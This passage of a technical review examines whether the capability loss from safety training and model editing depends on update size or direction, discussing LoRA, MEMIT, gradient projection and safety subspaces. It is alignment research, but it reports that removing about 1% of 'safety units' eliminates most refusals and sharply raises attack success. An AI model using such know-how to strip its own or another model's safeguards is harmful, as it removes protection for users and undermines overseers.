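Gentle LoRA raised the average error about 20 times as much as the noise did and nearly tripled perplexity, which the noise barely changed. Update size can't explain the difference, since the norms matched layer by layer. The difference fits Peng and colleagues' finding that trained updates line up with directions of high curvature. Random noise is therefore a lenient control, because full fine-tuning could do much more harm than noise of the same size.

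Anand emphasizes that gentle LoRA left MMLU unchanged to four decimal places. The scores are all multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. A small loss of capability could therefore have gone unnoticed, and MEMIT's drop of 2.25 points could be due to chance.

The size of the update also mattered. Anand repeated the noise test at five severities. At the highest, MMLU fell to 0.3725 and perplexity rose to 25.97, but the average error rose by only 0.0876, less than under gentle LoRA or MEMIT. So a larger random change can do more damage than a trained edit on one measure and less on another.

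Matching the norm in every layer also doesn't capture how the layers' changes combine. Anand measured how widely the model's preference between the two answers varied from fact to fact. MEMIT's full update cut this spread to 0.62 of its original value, but applying any one of the five layers' updates alone left it between 0.97 and 1.03. If the layers acted independently, their separate effects should add up to the full reduction of 0.38, but they added up to only about 0.03.

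#### When the edit has already wrecked the model

Another control kept the editing procedure but trained each fact toward an answer that belonged to a different fact. After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, the spread fell to about half its original value with either the real or the shuffled answers (0.45 in one run and 0.49 in the other). The editing procedure, rather than the particular facts, must have caused most of that change. After 1,000 edits, training on shuffled answers destroyed the model, so the control was no longer informative.

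Noise of matched norm can fail as a control in the same way. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, aggressive LoRA lowered MMLU to 0.2125, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four options. Noise of the same size also destroyed the model. Once both models are guessing, their scores can't show any difference between the edits, so this result is not evidence that only size matters. Anand therefore warns that a norm-matched control is only useful if the edit it matches has left the model working.

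MEMIT on Mistral and AlphaEdit on Qwen also fell to about chance, but the success rate for changing the chosen facts stayed at 1.00, so it did not reveal the damage. A safety study could make the same mistake by matching the size of a full update to that of a targeted edit after which the model refuses every harmful request only because it no longer works. For example, it would be useless to match Zhao and colleagues' ten-pass run, which scored zero on general ability.

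### One norm along different directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, fixed the norm and varied the direction systematically. They split each MLP matrix of LLaMA3-8B into its singular terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each of which reads the input along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ. They sorted the terms from strongest to weakest and split them into ten groups, each with a tenth of the total strength. For each group G, they then built the perturbation

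Δ = Σⱼ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with j in G and every αᵢⱼ drawn at random

and rescaled it to a fixed Frobenius norm ε. Adding it to the matrix garbles the response to one group of input directions and leaves the response to the others unchanged.

They tested the perturbed models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as recognizing paraphrases and judging grammar. Perturbing the groups that hold the strongest 20% of the total strength sharply lowered performance, while perturbing the weakest 30% had little or no effect. They report the same pattern for output directions. In a separate test, they rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest terms, up to 5% of the total strength, and the model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance.

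This rules out any version of the size explanation in which the Frobenius norm alone determines the damage. A version based on another norm might still hold, because the groups contain different numbers of terms. A strong term takes up more of a group's tenth, so the strongest group has the fewest terms. Suppose it has 100 terms and the weakest group has 900. With the same Frobenius norm, each term in the strongest group changes three times as much as each term in the weakest. Matching the spectral norm instead would shrink the strongest group's perturbation and might reduce its effect.

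Strong directions also may not be the right ones to protect. *Fora* (2026) points out that they mark where the weights are large, which may not be where a given capability lies. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, locate the fragility in the weakest directions instead. They decompose the model's hidden representations rather than its weights, and divide the change along each direction by the usual size of the signal there. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction is about 128 million times as strong as the weakest, so the same absolute change is about 128 million times as large relative to the weakest signal as to the strongest.

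The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Ren and colleagues' theorem is about relative distortion, and they don't assume that weak directions carry anything useful. Zhang and colleagues measured task performance directly, so their result is the better evidence about capability loss.

Zhang and colleagues also built an editing method, REVIVE, that removes the parts of an update that touch the strongest directions. It preserved much more general ability over 10,000 edits, but it did not hold update size fixed. In one layer of GPT-J, the L2 norm of the edited matrix rose from 105.5 to 20,947 with MEMIT alone, but only to 163.5 with REVIVE added. These norms imply that the total change to the matrix was at most 269 with REVIVE (the sum of its starting and final norms) and at least 20,841 with MEMIT alone (the difference between them), or at least 77 times as large. Much of REVIVE's success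 could therefore be due to its smaller updates.

### Equal-norm changes to activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without changing its weights. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 72 rewordings of multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-32B answered the original questions correctly but the reworded ones wrongly. For each rewording, they subtracted its activation from the original question's activation, at layer 54 and the last word of the prompt. They then added half of this difference to the reworded question's activation and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same norm.

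| Change | Improvement in margin | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| half the correction | 2.153 | 51.4 |
| random | 0.013 | 2.78 |
| random, perpendicular to the correction | −0.005 | 1.56 |

The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. The 95% interval for the gap between the correction and the random change is 1.73 to 2.59, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

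The effect also depended on the layer. When Hu and colleagues applied a smaller correction of the same norm to each layer, the margin improved by 0.023 at layer 40, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56.

#### The geometric confound

Hu and colleagues identify a problem with comparing directions this way, which is that changes of the same size can end at very different distances from the original activation, which is known to work. A step of any given length gets closest to that activation by heading straight for it. If the step starts 10 away, moving 5 along the correction leaves a distance of 5, while moving 5 perpendicular to it leaves √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2.

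One experiment on Qwen kept the distance from the original activation fixed and swapped in only a sideways direction from another rewording of the same question that hadn't fooled the model. This corrected 33 of 44 wrong answers (75%), compared with about 39% for matched random directions. The reverse swap made 34% of the correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions.

The experiment on Gemma 4 31B compared corrections borrowed from other questions with their mirror images, which take the activation equally close to the original. The mirror images usually brought a later layer's activation closer to its original state than the borrowed corrections did, but they corrected 8 wrong answers in 192 trials, against 10 for the borrowed corrections. Direction clearly affected the computation in both models, but there is good evidence only for Qwen that it affected the answers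 when the distance from the original activation was equal.

At an earlier layer of Gemma, random changes of matched norm often disrupted answers that had stayed correct after the rewording.

Smaller studies of refusal and abstention are just as mixed. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions of similar magnitude had no clear effect on how often models declined to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found the same when the added vector was small, but when it was longer than the activation, one of three random directions replaced 16 of 30 refusals with wrong answers. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), random directions sometimes increased refusals at least as much as a direction chosen for its link to sycophancy.

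#### From activations to weights

Activation results don't carry over directly to weights, for three reasons.

Adding a fixed vector to an activation changes it by the same amount whatever the activation is, but a weight change ΔW changes the output by ΔW·x, which depends on the input x. For example, if ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), its norm is 1, and it changes the output by 10 when the input is (10, 0) but by nothing when the input is (0, 10). Two weight updates of equal norm can therefore change activations by very different amounts on the same prompt.

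Hu and colleagues also calculated a separate correction for each question, using the activation from the version of that question that the model answered correctly. A safety edit must use one set of weight changes for all prompts, including those with no better activation to copy.

Their test also measures a different outcome. It measures whether a change repairs one wrong answer, while the safety tax is about whether a change leaves thousands of unrelated answers intact.

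### Do safety edits choose harmless directions?

If updates of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, a targeted edit might preserve capabilities because its direction is harmless, but its direction could also be a harmful one. Suppose that updates of length 1 lower reasoning scores by 0 to 20 points, depending on their direction. A safety mask might then produce an update that lowers the score by 15 points, while full fine-tuning produces one of the same length that lowers it by 5. Direction would matter a great deal in this case, but it would be wrong to say that targeting preserves capabilities by finding a less harmful direction.

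Shi and colleagues' bound implies that if the masked step is perpendicular to the general-task gradient, a step a tenth as long gains a tenth as much safety and does at most a hundredth of the harm. But they did not measure how close real safety edits come to being perpendicular.

In an older, more direct experiment, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. The edit changes weights throughout the model, so it isn't targeted in the usual sense, but they chose its direction for its link to toxicity. As a control, they used a random vector of the same magnitude.

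| Edit | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| random vector | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| subtracted toxicity vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |

Only the chosen direction reduced toxicity, but it harmed capabilities slightly more than the random direction did. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxicity less than the chosen direction and raised perplexity more. The comparison with fine-tuning is the one that matters for the safety tax, but it did not hold update size fixed.

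Ilharco and colleagues ran the same test on image classifiers, trying to remove the ability to do eight tasks. In the largest model, average accuracy on those tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0% with the chosen direction and to 60.9% with a random one. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9% with both. They tuned the multiple on held-out data, which may have evened out the ImageNet losses. If they tuned it separately for each vector, the final lengths may also differ.

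Other evidence suggests that directions linked to safety aren't separate from those used in general learning. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the strongest directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions. In both cases, the part they kept made up the same share of the update's squared length, so the comparison holds size fixed.

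The parts along the alignment directions generally improved mathematics more than the random parts did, and they also made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are sensitive to training of any kind, not specific to safety. The differences were small. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the two random controls. On a small Qwen model, one random control scored slightly higher than the alignment directions.

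They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removing the part of the update along the alignment directions. Mathematics scores fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. If safety had its own directions, removing them should have spared mathematics. They tested only whole subspaces, so a mask over individual weights might still separate safety from mathematics better.

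The choice of weights in the sycophancy edit did spare ordinary benchmarks, but the edit damaged a useful ability closely related to its target. Llama became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources such as textbooks and experts. When such a source gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 before the edit and by 2.86 after it. In Qwen, the increase shrank from 24.86 to 18.72.

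Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About 39% of the 1,000 weights selected in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy edit, compared with only about 1% for a selection based on plain factual recall. This overlap would make it hard to remove the sycophancy without also removing some of the useful updating, however small the edit, and none of the 12 capability tests revealed that loss.

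## Training methods that change the direction of updates

A mask affects an update's direction only indirectly, by stopping some weights from changing. Researchers can also control it directly, by finding the directions that general abilities depend on and preventing updates along them, while leaving every weight trainable. If direction matters more than size, these methods should preserve abilities without a mask or a limit on update size.

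### Orthogonal gradient projection

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a method of this kind for safety training, called OGPSA.

1. The researchers compute the gradient of the model's loss on small batches from two general tasks, giving helpful answers and giving truthful ones. Each task has only 200 examples.
2. They turn the two gradients into a basis, meaning perpendicular directions of length 1. They scale the first gradient to length 1, subtract from the second gradient the part that lies along the first, and scale what remains. If almost nothing remains, they drop it.
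3. At each training step, they compute the safety gradient g and subtract the part that lies along each basis vector u, which leaves g − Σ(g·u)u. They update the weights with this projected gradient.
4. They recompute the basis every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 steps in direct preference optimization, because the gradients change as the weights move.

This sets the slope term in the local expansion to zero for the two chosen tasks. The curvature term remains, and the method gives no guarantee for any other task.

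For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its safety gradient is (3, 4) and its general-task gradient is (0, −2). Normalizing the general-task gradient gives the basis vector (0, −1). The part of the safety gradient along this vector is (0, 4), and subtracting it leaves a projected gradient of (3, 0). The table shows the first-order effects of one step at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Step | Length | Fall in safety loss | Rise in general loss |
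|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| projected | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0 |
| plain, shortened to the same length | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.048 |
| plain, shortened to the same safety gain | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.029 |

For the same safety gain, the projected step is longer than the plain one but doesn't raise the general loss to first order. A plain step of equal length improves safety more but raises the general loss somewhat. Projection also has a drawback when the plain step would help both tasks. If the general gradient were (0, 2), the plain step would lower the general loss by 0.08, and projection would lose that benefit.

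### Safety and capability after projection

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 unsafe prompts paired with refusals. The table shows the results of supervised training. StrongReject measures resistance to prompts designed to get around refusals, SimpleQA tests factual recall, IFEval tests instruction following, and AdvGLUE tests performance on language tasks with misleading wording. Higher scores are better on all four.

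| Model | Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 77.55 |
| Qwen | plain | 90.48 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 69.48 |
| Qwen | plain, then averaged with original | 66.65 | 2.24 | 61.74 | 73.82 |
| Qwen | LoRA | 95.54 | 0.67 | 51.39 | 69.78 |
| Qwen | projected | 87.37 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 69.72 |
| Llama | none | 56.59 | 1.90 | 67.28 | 46.30 |
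| Llama | plain | 97.27 | 0.72 | 57.12 | 41.92 |
| Llama | plain, then averaged with original | 77.34 | 1.43 | 63.96 | 44.92 |
| Llama | LoRA | 96.62 | 0.42 | 51.20 | 40.73 |
| Llama | projected | 94.81 | 2.88 | 60.26 | 43.59 |

Projection prevented most of the loss in instruction following on Qwen and about a third of it on Llama. It also lowered Qwen's safety score by about 3 points. The IFEval scores are consistent with a test of 541 prompts, which would give each score a standard error of about 2 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the 5.7-point gain on Qwen is just under two standard errors of the difference.

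The gain on SimpleQA is more consistent. It appeared in both models after supervised training, after preference optimization and after the two in sequence. Some of it may reflect fewer refusals, since a model trained only to refuse might also decline hard factual questions. The projected Llama model also scored higher than the original, which the theory doesn't predict, because projection is supposed to leave general losses unchanged rather than lower them.

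LoRA did worse than plain training on instruction following. Its learning rate was 100 times as high, so this fits the earlier evidence that LoRA doesn't protect a model at high learning rates.

### Is projection just a shorter step?

The paper doesn't compare projection with an unprojected step of equal length. If c is the share of the safety gradient's length that lies in the protected subspace, projection multiplies the gradient's length by √(1 − c²). Projection therefore shortens the gradient by only 5% when c = 0.3, and by half when c = 0.87. The paper doesn't report c.

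Removing a small component from every step could shorten the final update proportionally more than it shortens each step if that component always points the same way, because consistent components add up across steps while random ones partly cancel. If training used Adam, its rescaling would offset much of the shortening and also turn each step so that it was no longer exactly perpendicular to the general gradients.

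Averaging the weights from before and after training provides a rough control because it shortens the update without changing its direction, halving it if both sets of weights count equally. On Qwen, averaging recovered 4.4 points of IFEval but lowered StrongReject by 23.8 points, and projection did better on both benchmarks. On Llama, averaging recovered 6.8 points of IFEval and lowered safety by 19.9 points. If that trade-off is roughly linear, an average closer to the trained weights that lowered safety by 2.5 points, as projection did, would have recovered only about 0.8 points of IFEval, compared with 3.1 for projection.

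This is fairly good evidence that changing the update's direction had an effect that shortening it alone could not. But on AdvGLUE, averaging recovered 4.3 of the 8.1 points Qwen had lost, while projection recovered only 0.2. A shorter update may protect abilities that the reference tasks don't cover.

#### Changing the reference tasks

Two other runs on Qwen each protected a single direction during supervised training. Protecting only the helpfulness gradient gave scores of 1.16 on SimpleQA and 58.04 on IFEval, while protecting only the truthfulness gradient gave 3.70 and 62.85. Both runs removed one direction from each step, so the choice of direction probably mattered, although the model trained with the truthfulness gradient protected was also 5.5 points less safe on StrongReject.

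When 200 school mathematics problems replaced both reference sets, SimpleQA rose to 3.44 and IFEval to 60.63. Weaker safety can't explain these gains, because StrongReject was 91.23, slightly above plain training. A mathematics gradient thus protected factual recall, which suggests that the gradients of different general tasks share a component.

The basis also had to be updated during training. When the researchers computed it only once, the model scored 1.02 on SimpleQA and 58.04 on IFEval, barely better than with plain training. The run lasted only about 230 steps, so the directions to protect must change quickly.

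In preference optimization, the StrongReject score rose from 63.60 without projection to 65.04 when the researchers refreshed the basis every ten steps, 72.64 when they did so every five steps, and 80.59 every two. This doesn't fit the theory, because removing part of the safety gradient should slow safety training. Projection must have had some effect beyond avoiding interference.

### Protecting the directions a capability uses

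*Fora* presents a method that uses a layer's inputs instead of gradients. If an update doesn't act on the directions in which those inputs are large when the model translates, it will barely affect translation.

The researchers run 500 to 1,000 unlabelled translation prompts through the model and record the activations that enter each weight matrix. They find the 16 directions with the most activity, which form the columns of a matrix Q, and train an update of the form

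ΔW = P_U M P_Q, where P_Q = I − QQᵀ

M is a full matrix of trainable numbers. P_Q removes the protected part of the input before the input reaches M. For example, if Q is the single direction (1, 0) and the input is (10, 1), M receives only (0, 1). P_U stops M from writing to the 100 strongest output directions of the original matrix. The full method also includes some scaling factors, which made almost no difference here.

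#### Changing only the source of the projection

The most useful experiment replaces Q with the 100 input directions that the original weight matrix amplifies most. This protects directions in which the weights are large instead of directions that the capability uses. Both versions start from the same Qwen3-1.7B model and use the same data, learning rate, output projection and number of trainable weights.

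| Ability to keep | New task | Measure of old ability | Before | Full fine-tuning | Weight directions protected | Capability directions protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| translation | sentence parsing | perplexity (lower is better) | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| translation | school mathematics | perplexity (lower is better) | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| school mathematics | translation | accuracy (%) | 49.70 | 47.43 | 47.05 | 48.84 |

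Protecting the weight directions preserved abilities no better than ordinary full fine-tuning, so projection alone isn't enough. Protecting the capability directions prevented most of the loss of abilities, and in the first and third settings it beat the other projection on all five random seeds. Both versions learned the new tasks about equally well. Their accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other on parsing and mathematics, and the capability version scored slightly lower on translation.

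This comparison comes close to separating direction from size, because it matches learning and almost everything about training. But it doesn't match the length of the updates, which the paper doesn't report. The less protective version blocks 100 directions and the better one only 16, which suggests that size isn't the explanation. However, those 16 may account for more of the gradient. A matrix's gradient is built from its inputs, so if the new task produces strong activity along those 16 directions, blocking them removes a large part of the gradient.

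It is also unclear how specific the protected directions are to one capability. The researchers calculate Q without subtracting the average activation, so its strongest direction may be common to most text. Protecting only four directions preserved mathematics almost as well as protecting 16 (48.63% against 48.84%), as we would expect if a few common directions provided most of the protection. The researchers plan a control with random directions, but directions taken from an unrelated task would be a stricter control.

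In the first setting, an L2 penalty on distance gave a perplexity of 4.75, essentially the same as with no protection. The penalty may have been too weak, since the paper gives neither its strength nor the distance moved.

In a separate test, only the scaling factors were trained, about 330,000 numbers in a model with 1.7 billion weights. Training so few numbers gave little protection, since GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.7% after training on new word problems.

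None of these experiments involved safety training. A safety version of the experiments would train the model on refusals while protecting the directions the model uses for reasoning. This would work only if harmful prompts produced enough activity outside those directions for the model to learn to refuse.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights each. They ran four experiments, three on weights and one on activations.

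The first kept only the part of a mathematics update or a harmful update that lay along the strongest directions of the alignment update. As a control, it did the same with random directions. Keeping a quarter of the directions left an update about half as long as the full one. The table shows how much of fine-tuning's effect survived in that case, calculated from the reported scores. The random columns average two controls.

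| Model | Mathematics gain, alignment directions (%) | Mathematics gain, random (%) | Harmfulness gain, alignment directions (%) | Harmfulness gain, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35 | 15 | 39 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues' view that the alignment directions amplify all learning fits the two smallest models well. In the three larger models, the alignment directions affected harmfulness more clearly than mathematics, so they may be partly specific to safety. The mathematics figures for these larger models are rough because fine-tuning raised their accuracy by only 7 to 11 points.

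The second experiment removed the alignment directions from updates trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full update had raised mathematics accuracy from 47% to 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16. Removing the directions lowered both. MMLU accuracy and refusals of harmless prompts stayed almost constant in the two Qwen models tested, so general damage or excessive refusal can't explain the result.

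#### Overlap in weights and activations

The third experiment tested whether any other set of directions could be specific to safety. For each update, it took the fewest output directions that account for a given share of the update's squared length. It then measured the overlap between pairs of these sets, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if one contains the other. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, we would expect the most overlap between the alignment and harmful updates, because they change safety in opposite ways.

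Those two updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training recipe, which could have increased their overlap. But when Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the alignment update with one from dedicated safety training, the new update overlapped more with the useful update than with the harmful one, which a shared starting point can't explain.

Complete overlap doesn't mean that two updates interfere. For example, an update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) both use every output direction in the plane, so their overlap is 1. But the products of their matching entries sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so the updates are perpendicular.

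In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations from 5,000 mathematics prompts with those from two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. All three sets of activations overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two harmful sets didn't always overlap most with each other. This test emphasizes the directions with the most activity, so it could miss a weak signal that still controls refusals. They accept that changing a single activation direction can turn refusals on or off in a particular model, but reject the stronger claim that safety has a stable linear subspace of its own.

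### The case for a small set of safety units

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) observe that a model able to answer a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs. They propose that safety training mainly teaches the model to choose between answering and refusing, along with a few stock refusals. If so, a small part of the network could be enough for this.

To find that part, Li and Kim scored each unit (a neuron or attention channel) by the variance of its activity multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weights, once with general prompts and once with safety prompts. Units with low scores on both are redundant. Those that score much higher on safety prompts are safety units, those that score much higher on general prompts are utility units, and the rest are called complex. Li and Kim then removed one group at a time and measured the average accuracy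 on six general tests and the attack success rate without a system prompt (the standing instructions that usually precede a conversation).

| Model | Units removed | Share of units (%) | General accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | none | 0 | 58.3 | 18 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | safety | 1.3 | 56.9 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | utility | 13.3 | 42.7 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | redundant | 14.8 | 55.5 | 19 |
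| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 0 | 61.2 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | safety | 1.4 | 57.6 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | utility | 6.8 | 44.4 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | redundant | 6.6 | 60.8 | 24 |

Removing just over 1% of the units eliminated most refusals and lowered general accuracy by only a few points. But about 71% of Llama-2's units were complex, meaning that most of the network served both refusal and general ability, which agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues. The units a model needs for refusing aren't necessarily the best ones to train, as the work on editing facts showed.

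Li and Kim suggest avoiding the safety tax by training only redundant units. They tested this on Llama-7B with general instructions, not safety data. Training the redundant 20% raised the GSM8K score from 9.2 to 13.4, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 8.8. But a drop of 0.4 points left little loss to avoid. Full fine-tuning also raised MMLU from 32.2 to 37.8, while training the redundant units raised it only to 33.7, with twice as many passes through the data. We can't tell from these results whether training only redundant units would protect reasoning during safety training.

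### An earlier study of the safety update

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined the update itself. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and object counted as unsafe. They also compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models with their chat versions.

The safety update wrote mostly to output directions that the original matrix barely used, and it responded strongly to unsafe inputs but hardly at all to safe ones. In a test of this finding, multiplying the update by a factor α greater than 1 made small models that had received supervised safety training more resistant to attacks, and they still performed well on safe inputs.

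A larger update improved safety without damaging other abilities, which is direct evidence against the size explanation, at least in small models. If ΔW·x is zero for safe inputs, doubling ΔW does not change how the model processes them.

The safety tax on reasoning models shows that real updates can also change behaviour on safe inputs. The training data may explain the difference. Jain and colleagues included safe inputs with normal answers, so training favoured changing the model's behaviour only on unsafe ones. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal dataset contains only refusals, so nothing in it discourages changes to how the model solves mathematics problems.

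### How an update can avoid shared directions

A projection can protect reasoning even if safety has no subspace of its own. Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 1) on mathematics prompts and (1, 0) on harmful ones. These vectors overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. If an update's effect is proportional to the first number minus the second, it can teach the model to refuse harmful prompts, where the difference is 1, without changing the layer's output on mathematics prompts, where the difference is 0.

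Tasks other than safety can also use the direction of this update. If translation prompts produce activations of (0, 1), the update changes translation by −1. A search for a direction that only safety uses would then fail, but a projection built from mathematics prompts would still protect mathematics.

In this example, protecting translation as well would leave no direction in which to teach refusals. A model with billions of weights has far more directions, but Peng and colleagues found that new updates tend to lie in the same small subspace as the directions to which old tasks are most sensitive. Each additional ability that a projection protects may therefore leave less of the safety gradient to learn from.
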